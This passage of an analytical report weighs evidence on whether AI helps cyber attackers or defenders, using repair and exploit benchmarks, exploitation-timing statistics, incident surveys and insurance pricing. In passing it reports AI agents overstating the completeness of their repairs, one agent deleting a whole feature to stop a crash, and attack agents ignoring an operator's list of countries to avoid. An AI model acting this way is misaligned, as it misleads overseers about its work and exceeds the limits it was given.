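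The third collection holds 209 published flaws in how programs handle memory. An attack succeeded if its input produced the visible signs of the flaw. A repair succeeded if the program still built and those signs disappeared, which is a weaker test than the one used in the unpublished environments. Both tasks came with the same crash report.

| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack, percentage points | 95% interval |
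|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 | −18.0 to −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 | −38.0 to −6.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 | −1.8 to +15.1 |

The flaws come from only 46 code repositories, and flaws in the same repository tend to resemble each other. The intervals account for this. GPT-5.3-Codex's interval includes zero, so its lead in repair is inconclusive.

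GPT-5.5 made 40 more successful attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more successful repairs. As a result, GPT-5.3-Codex was more successful at repair than at attack, while GPT-5.5 was more successful at attack. A defender who chose a model by this gap alone would pick GPT-5.3-Codex, even though it repairs slightly less.

Averages also obscure poor results on particular types of flaw. The collection includes 20 use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 but repaired only 11. An attacker needs to trigger only one such use, but a repair may have to establish when each part of the program can release the memory.

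### Repairs that stop only the first exploit

Heldt and colleagues also checked whether other exploits worked after the defender had stopped the original one. They examined 524 intervals in which the code did not change between tests, the original exploit failed, and they tried at least one other. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of these intervals (about 18%).

Some intervals captured work in progress, so this is not a failure rate for finished repairs. Many intervals also came from the same sessions, so they are not independent. The figure could be too low for the code tested, because the researchers could count only exploits that somebody had tried.

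Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *P2Patch*. One AI agent repaired a published flaw until the original exploit failed, and then another agent attacked the repaired program. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacker found a further exploit for the same flaw. Each time it succeeded, the first agent had to improve the repair, for up to four rounds. In four of the eight runs that reached the last round, the repair failed again. The system rejected exact repeats of an earlier exploit but did not automatically check whether a new one used a different route, so 41 is an upper limit on the number of runs in which the attacker found a different route.

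Official repairs have the same weakness. In 2016 the maintainers of plexus-utils, a library used in building Java programs, fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the folder where the program unpacked it. Their fix checked that each file's destination began with the folder's name, so if the permitted folder was called "shop", an archive could still write to a neighbouring folder called "shop-backup". The maintainers closed that gap in 2025.

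Iranmanesh and colleagues found gaps in the official fixes for 40 of their 101 flaws. Maintainers later closed 14 of the gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* cites a much lower estimate, that about 7% of security patches fail to fix the flaw fully and another 5% introduce a new one. The two figures cover different sets of patches and also depend on how hard people looked for gaps. Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote exploits by hand to look for them.

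In PatchBench, Shen and colleagues gave 11 agents 213 flaws in C and C++ programs to repair and applied increasingly strict checks to each repair. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original exploit in 97.2% of tasks. In 81.7%, it stopped every variant of the exploit that fuzzers had generated. Only 59.2% of its repairs also left the program behaving correctly on harmless inputs. Across all 11 agents, testing only the original exploit made the success rate look 1.83 times as high as it was.

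The agents' most common mistake was to add a check where the program crashed when the cause lay elsewhere. One agent stopped a crash in nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole feature that contained it. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, so agents would probably do better on randomly selected flaws.

Checking against only the original exploit also misranked the agents. GPT-5 came fourth of 11 on that check but eighth on the full set of tests.

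In another experiment, Heldt and colleagues had attacking and defending agents take turns on the same software. The attacker could read each repair before responding. It won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender went first and changed the code, but a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the repair failed to build or broke the program. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, the attacker read the repair, and a later test recorded a successful attack. The number of other wins that happened this way is unknown. The agents carried their work from one round to the next, so a bad early repair could lose the defender several rounds.

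These results matter to assessors because a penetration tester often ends a job by rerunning the exploit in the report. If it fails, the tester marks the flaw as closed, and an insurer may rely on that. Suppose a company repairs ten flaws and each repair independently has a 92-in-524 chance of leaving another way in. The chance that at least one flaw is still open is 1 − (432/524)¹⁰, or about 85%, even if the tester has marked them all closed. The real failure rate for finished repairs may well differ, but even at a modest rate, the chance that some flaw remains open rises quickly with the number of repairs.

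In a better retest, the tester looks for the mistake behind the exploit, trying variants of the input and other parts of the program that may contain the same mistake. The tester should also confirm that legitimate uses still work. If a web shop doesn't check who owns an order, for example, the tester would try invoices and delivery addresses as well as the order page in the original report.

Agents' own reports of their repairs are unreliable. Agents reported complete repairs of unpublished flaws in 12 cases where the score was known, and nine of those repairs earned less than full credit. Heldt and colleagues describe this as overstatement and do not conclude that the agents meant to deceive.

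Automated retesting is cheap, but some attacks still succeed. Iranmanesh and colleagues' system cost $2.09 per flaw with repeated attacks, compared with $0.45 for a single repair attempt. It blocked 84.7% of a set of attacks that neither agent had seen and that the official fixes stop, up from 78.1%. It also blocked 62.5% of the attacks that the official fixes had missed, up from 42.1%.

### Two tests from 2025

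In August 2025, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Systems built by seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help, searching open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted and trying to repair them. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43.

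Published percentages for this result conflict because DARPA corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* give figures based on the original total, 77% found and 61% repaired. The corrected total gives 86% found and 68% repaired. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a study by organisers and finalists, also counts 63 flaws. DARPA's page still wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, when it is a share of all the planted flaws. The systems repaired 43 of the 54 flaws they found, or about 80%.

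That 80% can't be compared with an attack score. Teams could prove a flaw existed with an input that crashed the program, which is easier than writing an exploit that takes control of it. A repair also earned three to six points and such an input only one or two, so teams had good reason to concentrate on repairs. Several systems stopped working partway through, so the total reflects reliability as well as skill.

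The organisers tested each repair against the crashing inputs from every team, which is a stricter check than replaying one exploit. The later study shows why this was worthwhile. Its researchers gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, a general programming agent, running the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 53 repairs that passed the automatic checks, human reviewers judged 20 wrong.

Specialised systems like those in the contest can become outdated quickly. Shen and colleagues ran the top three on newer models, and the winner, Atlantis, solved 48.4% of the PatchBench tasks. Codex solved more with one of the same models and a smaller budget. Parts of Atlantis follow fixed steps that its designers wrote for weaker models.

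A few months before the final, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each agent had up to three attempts to exploit each flaw and three to repair it. Codex with OpenAI's o3 model repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5%, while Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. On these figures, AI seemed to favour defenders.

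However, the same o3 model repaired only 35% and exploited 37.5% in a simpler harness that gave it just a command line. Codex and Claude Code come with tools for reading and editing files, which help more with repairs than with exploits, so much of the apparent advantage for defence came from the harness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that attack tests can understate a model's abilities if the testers don't draw them out. BountyBench also checked each repair against only one exploit and the program's own tests, so the 90% would probably be lower under checks as strict as PatchBench's.

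### Is an attack easier to automate because success is easier to check?

*Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026), a report for the consultancy Futurum Group, argues that training should improve AI models at attack more easily than at defence. Models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check thousands of attempts without human help. A computer can check whether an exploit runs, but it is harder to check that a system is safe, because that depends on every route an attacker might take. Montenegro expects stronger models to widen the gap between attack and defence about as often as they narrow it.

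In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) make the same argument and call success in attack "self-certifying". Their benchmark also shows how the lack of such a signal hampers defenders. Agents had to find and repair flaws planted in 250 real programs, with no hint of what or where the flaws were. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It succeeded in 67% of single attempts, and on 79% of the tasks at least one of its four attempts succeeded. A defender benefits from the extra attempts only by knowing which repair is correct. The researchers knew because they had written the exploits and the other checks themselves. An attacker who makes four attempts can see which exploit works and use it.

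The results for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 fit the explanation, since the later model improved far more at attack than at repair. But two models are weak evidence, and the flaws left to repair may have been the difficult ones.

The cryptographic results fit this explanation less well. A broken cipher or forged signature is easy to verify, yet the systems failed at every attack in the group where repair scored 0.750. A clear signal doesn't help much if almost no attempt succeeds. Attackers also lack a clear signal for many business-logic flaws, and the RedHerring decoys work because checking a suspected flaw takes far longer than proposing one. Montenegro accepts that a failed exploit never proves a system safe.

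A computer can easily check repairs too, by confirming that the program builds, that its tests pass and that the known exploit fails. Models get a great deal of practice at programming tasks with checks like these, which may help explain the strong repair scores in BountyBench. But a bad repair can pass all of these checks. The difficulty of checking repairs therefore explains why some fail against a second exploit better than it explains any general shortage of repairs.

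Montenegro goes too far in claiming that better models will never give defenders the signal they lack. Defenders can use the attacker's signal themselves, as Iranmanesh and colleagues did, because each successful attack on a repair proves the repair is incomplete and shows where. The method can't prove that a repair is complete, but it should find more gaps as attacking models improve.

Montenegro also recommends relying more on defences that people can check directly. One is segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder on one machine can't reach the rest. Another is a login method that stops fake websites from capturing credentials. An assessor can test segmentation, for example, by checking whether the office computers can reach the payment server, and the result is useful even if every scanner has missed a flaw in one of those computers.

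## What incidents, claims and prices show

Records of real break-ins, unlike controlled tests, reflect whether criminals use a flaw and how long owners take to install the fix. Most of these records come from security firms and insurers, which count different events and often sell protection against the events they count.

Commentators tend to conflate three separate claims: that attacks are faster, that there are more of them and that they cost more. A criminal who exploits a flaw three days sooner may still break into the same number of companies, and a hundred small break-ins may cost less than one large theft.

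### How soon attackers use a flaw

Mandiant measures time to exploit from the release of a patch to the first known attack, averaged over the flaws that attackers used. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026) concluded from this in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists.

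Attackers may well use flaws before a patch exists, but the mean time from patch to attack can't show how often. Suppose attackers used nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it. The mean is (9 × 3 − 97) / 10 = −7 days, even though a patch was available first in nine cases out of ten. The pattern was the opposite in Mandiant's 2023 data. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that attackers used 97 of that year's 138 exploited flaws before a patch and 41 after. The mean was still plus five days, presumably because a few attacks came very late.

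Mandiant also has to estimate some attack dates because victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Mandiant's 2023 analysis covered only flaws disclosed that year. If it made the 2025 estimate the same way, it allowed only a few months for a first attack on a flaw disclosed in December 2025, and later first attacks could raise the average.

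VulnCheck lists flaws that attackers have used, however old the flaws are, and measures the time to exploitation from the day the CVE is published. It added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, and attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). The share was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so it has returned to about its 2024 level.

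This share can fall without attackers slowing down. If they start using old flaws they had previously ignored, the total grows and the share attacked on the first day shrinks. The number of these early attacks did fall slightly, from about 128 per half-year in 2025 to about 116 in six months. VulnCheck uses the publication date as a stand-in for when defenders learn of a flaw, although some makers warn their customers earlier.

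| Measure | Clock starts at | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, mean time to exploit | Release of a fix | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025, estimated) |
| VulnCheck, share attacked by the first day | CVE publication | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck, median time to first evidence of an attack | CVE publication | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
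| Rapid7, median time to listing by the US government | Publication of the flaw | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Rapid7, mean time to listing by the US government | Publication of the flaw | 61 days | 28.5 days |

VulnCheck's median fell by a third while its first-day share also fell, so attackers seem to have sped up mainly on flaws that were already public. An increase in newly published flaws may explain part of the drop in the median. Makers and researchers published 45% more CVEs than in the previous six months, and when a larger share of known flaws is new, the flaws attackers pick will tend to be newer even if their habits stay the same.

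The security firm Rapid7 measures the time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the US cybersecurity agency's list of exploited flaws. The figures in the table come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* and depend on how quickly the agency updates its list as well as on how quickly attackers act. Rapid7 found that attackers took three days on average to exploit high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).

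Rapid7 also found that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That is a share of the flaws attackers exploited, and they never exploit most flaws. VulnCheck added only 1.4 flaws to its list for every 100 CVEs published in the first half of 2026. The 71% also can't describe the same set of flaws as VulnCheck's median of 80 days, because if 71% of attacks begin within a week, the median is a week or less.

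Despite these differences, the measures all show that attackers now use published flaws sooner than they did a few years ago. How much this matters depends on how fast owners patch. If companies close flaws steadily at the pace Moody's measured, half of them in 87 days, 96% are still open after five days and 93% after 8.5. The fall in Rapid7's median from 8.5 days to five therefore makes little difference to a typical company. It matters far more to a company that patches within a week, because it used to patch before the typical attack and no longer does.

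AI can't account for most of the long-term fall. Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023, before language models could do much of this work by themselves. Criminals have also found ways to save time without AI. When one group breaks in and passes the access to another, the median handover time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes this to the first group installing the second group's malware during the original break-in.

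### How many attacks there are

The number of disclosed flaws has grown much faster than the number attackers use. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Beazley Security, which the insurer Beazley owns, counted almost 37,000 CVEs in the third quarter, nearly 80% more than in the second (*Quarterly Threat Report*, 2026). Microsoft alone shipped more than 900 fixes in September, when 50 to 150 used to be normal.

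Hughes (2026), in *Beazley warns AI sends vulnerability disclosures soaring*, attributes much of this growth to AI, and Beazley Security explains that software makers are using it to search their own code. More disclosures can therefore be good news, since many of these flaws already existed. But every fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw, and someone has to install it. Most teams can't install 900 in a month.

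Counts of flaws that attackers have used are a better guide, though they conflict. Google found 141 flaws that were disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is about two thirds more per month. VulnCheck found that attackers used about 200 new flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in the first halves of 2024 and 2025. Google's figures cover two more months, and its list is much shorter, so a change in the kinds of attack it tracks would affect its count more.

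Attackers also get in without exploiting software flaws. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 32% of intrusions with an identified starting point began with exploits, and 11% began with voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving up access. A scanner that found every flaw in a company's software would not have stopped those calls or logins with stolen passwords.

Beazley Security's figures suggest that exploited flaws are becoming a more common starting point for ransomware attacks. Its clients reported 38% more ransomware incidents in the third quarter than in the second. Over the same period, the share that began with an exploited internet-facing service rose from 14% to 28%, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 67% to 47%.

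For every 100 incidents in the second quarter, there were 138 in the third. Exploited services rose from 14 to about 39 of these, which accounts for about 25 of the 38 extra incidents, while stolen credentials stayed about level, at 67 and then about 65. These figures assume that the shares, which cover only cases where Beazley Security could determine how the attacker got in, also hold for the rest. One quarter is also a short time, and a firm that gains clients will receive more reports even if the risk to each client stays the same.

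Ransomware groups listed 2,798 victims on their leak sites in the third quarter, 66% more than a year earlier. The groups control that count and have an incentive to exaggerate it. They usually name victims who have not paid, so the list can also grow because fewer companies pay.

The sharpest reported rise came in October 2026. Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported dramatic increases in breaches, many of between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Some news coverage described this as a doubling, which is the top of that range. Seven firms gave a change from October 2025.

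| Firm | Change in incidents, October 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | +200% |
| Kroll | +72% |
| LevelBlue | +60% |
| Rapid7 | +41% (severe incidents level) |
| Booz Allen | +27% |
| Sophos | None (billable hours up 23%) |
| Huntress | None |

The median reported rise in incidents is 41%. The firms chose their own definitions of an incident, and all of them benefit from public alarm about hacking. Two firms reported no rise, which makes the survey more credible because they had the same commercial reason to find one.

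Requests for help are a weaker measure than incidents because a company that calls three firms before one takes its case is counted three times. Sygnia turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June, and those victims presumably called other firms. This repeat counting may partly explain why requests rose more than incidents. GuidePoint Security, for example, reported a fivefold increase in calls from regular customers.

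October was also unusual because the PHP2Shell flaws became public on October 20, and some European governments took websites offline the next day. Website owners worried about the flaws may have looked harder for intruders and found some who had been there for months. Figures for November and December would show whether October was a peak or a new normal.

### How much of the rise AI explains

Investigators have documented a small but growing number of attacks in which AI carried out much of the attack itself. In 2025 Mandiant mostly found AI in supporting roles. Two malware families queried language models while running to avoid detection, and a third looked for AI tools on the victim's machine and used them to search for files. Kutscher concluded that 2025 was not the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

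The cases from 2026 go further. In one intrusion that Beazley Security investigated, AI agents tried several vulnerabilities until one worked, set up a way to return, spread to other machines and copied sensitive data. Investigators recovered the notes the agents kept on each stage. None of the techniques were new. Ezra and Zhang recount that the print-management attacks GreyNoise tracked compromised 11 organisations within 26 seconds of launch.

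In one of the few estimates of how often incidents involve AI, Rapid7 saw it in 8% of those it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, Townsend reported. Rapid7's incident count for October was 41% higher than a year earlier, or 141 incidents for every 100 a year earlier. If 8% of the 141 involved AI, that is about 11 incidents. Even if none of those would have happened without AI, they would explain only about a quarter of the rise. This calculation applies the third-quarter share to October, when AI use may have been higher.

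The 8% figure is probably too low. An exploit written by a model looks much like any other on the victim's server, which holds no record of the attacker's conversations with the model. Investigators tend to learn that an attacker used AI when the attacker is careless, as with the notes that Beazley Security recovered or the exploit_agent program that Google found on an exposed server.

Other pressures lead people to overstate attackers' use of AI. A breached organisation looks less negligent if its attacker had a powerful new tool, and security firms sell products against AI attacks. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions used AI, and that the Canadian government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. "Used AI"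 could mean that agents ran the whole break-in or that somebody had a chatbot improve an email.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) goes further than most in finding that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Greig's account of the same research, Google attributes the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, thinks attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches and public notices than to search for unknown flaws. Her suggestion fits the laboratory work on published fixes.

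VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 disclosed flaws that researchers credited to AI. That is 1.3%, about the rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that AI raises the number of flaws people can find without making each one more dangerous. The result is weak evidence of how criminals use AI themselves, because a criminal who finds a flaw with AI does not file a report crediting the model. The share could also rise, since attackers often first use a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

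Hemenway (2026), in *Hackers 'Learn in Real Time' As Agentic AI Drives 36% Uptick*, reported in August that AI agents had so far helped people research flaws faster than they had helped attackers exploit them. VulnCheck's data end in June. Most of the evidence of a surge comes from July onwards, so these findings may have become outdated since they appeared.

### Losses and insurance prices

Insurers split the cost of claims into frequency, the number of claims per policy, and severity, the average cost of a claim. An increase in incidents raises frequency but may lower severity. Suppose 2% of customers claim in a year and the average claim costs $200,000, so the insurer pays an average of $4,000 per policy. If incidents then rise by 41% and the extra ones cost only $50,000 each, the cost per policy rises by about 10%, to $4,410.

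Rapid7's experience resembles this example. Christiaan Beek, a vice president there, told Reuters that lower-level intrusions were rising sharply but the number of severe incidents had held steady. He was wary of the idea that attackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Sophos, by contrast, handled the same number of incidents but billed 23% more hours. If responders' fees are typical of other costs, incidents became more expensive.

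Neither firm measures insured losses. Nor do the Reuters survey or Beazley Security's headline figures, which count incidents clients reported rather than claims an insurer paid. The evidence for higher losses is therefore much weaker than the evidence for more attacks.

A few large thefts could also change total annual losses on their own. On October 29, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Reuters describes the theft alongside breaches that the industry attributes to AI tools, but doesn't explain what part AI played in it. If losses for 2026 are much higher than for 2025, analysts will need to check how much of the increase comes from this theft.

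Criminals may also lack the staff to profit from every break-in. One American company that Sygnia could not help decided to pay its ransom, and the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." AI can speed up break-ins more easily than negotiations, so the number of victims can grow faster than the money criminals collect. That may change if gangs automate negotiation too.

Insurance premiums were still falling in early October, even though Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, had warned that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold, according to Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*. The falling premiums are some evidence against Dimon's claim, because insurers lose money when they misjudge risk, but the risk of a claim is only one part of a premium.

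Suppose a premium of $1,000 covers $500 in expected claims, $300 in expenses and $200 in profit. Over the next year, competition from new insurers cuts the profit to $50, while expected claims rise by 10%, to $550. The new premium is $550 + $300 + $50 = $900, so the price falls by 10% even though the insurer thinks the risk has grown by 10%. Prices can also fall because customers have improved their defences, or because insurers have lowered the limit on what they will pay.

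In the example, a tenfold rise would take expected claims from $500 to $5,000, more than any cut in profit could offset. Falling premiums therefore show that insurers did not expect claims to increase nearly tenfold over the coming year. They don't rule out a smaller rise, and they are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster that has never appeared in the claims record. Dimon may also have meant the threat itself rather than losses from attacks that get past defences.

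Claims also arrive late, because an attacker has to get in, do damage and be noticed before a customer can claim. In the cases that Beazley Security could reconstruct, ransomware or extortion came two to three weeks after a victim was tricked into running the attacker's commands. Mandiant found that intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. An espionage intrusion that began at the end of October 2026 and went unnoticed for 122 days would come to light around the end of February 2027. The insurer then needs time to work out the cost, especially of lost business.

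Many insurance policies run for a year, so a price agreed in September 2026 will still apply when most of the claims from October's attacks arrive. Prices in early October 2026 could not have reflected either PHP2Shell or the October surge. The renewals of early 2027 will be the first good opportunity to see how prices respond.

### What experts expect

The National Academies expect attackers to gain in the near term but think defenders may gain in the longer run, because a defender can see its whole network while an attacker has to discover it piece by piece. An AI system that continuously checks, repairs and monitors a network could use that knowledge, and would improve as the defender's view of the network improved. The Academies think restrictions on the strongest models can allow time for this shift but will not last.

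Evidence from the third quarter fits the first half of that forecast. Disclosures jumped, patching was backlogged, and the share of ransomware attacks that began with exploited services doubled. There is less evidence for the second half. Software makers are finding far more of their own flaws, but Glasswing's queue of unpatched reports shows that much of the work between finding a flaw and repairing it still depends on people.

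*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, is more cautious. It concludes that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but that three developments could reverse this. The first is the cost of computing. If the best results require a lot of computing, defenders may be unable to afford it for every system they must protect, while an attacker can choose a few targets.

The UK AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6 at $85. At that price, a company with 2,000 systems would pay $170,000 to test each one once, while an attacker could try 20 of them for $1,700. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 an attempt, the company would pay $2,380. The argument that cost favours attackers therefore depends on the cheaper models being clearly worse, which they were in the same tests. It applies less to widely used software, because one scan by the maker can protect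 every customer who installs the resulting patch.

CNAS's second concern was that AI might carry out entire attacks without humans. In September 2025 it said AI was only beginning to be able to do this. Within a year, Beazley Security was investigating a case in which AI agents did almost all of the work, so this part of the argument no longer depends on a forecast.

A defender can't accept an unreliable tool that sometimes shuts down the wrong machine, but a criminal who doesn't mind collateral damage can. In the print-management attacks, the operator had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, and they ignored the list. This may have brought the operator some unwanted attention from the police, but a hospital's defensive agent could endanger patients if it ignored a list of machines to leave alone.

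Garrity argues from VulnCheck's data that the danger has so far been real but modest, and that giving defenders access to stronger models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The International AI Safety Report 2026 leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

The experts disagree partly because they were judging different periods. Garrity's data stop in June 2026, five months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Garrity thought wider access to strong models might change the rate of exploitation. CNAS wrote before Anthropic had announced Mythos. The disagreement about defenders' long-term prospects is harder to settle with incident data, because those prospects depend on whether organisations will change how they repair and run their systems.
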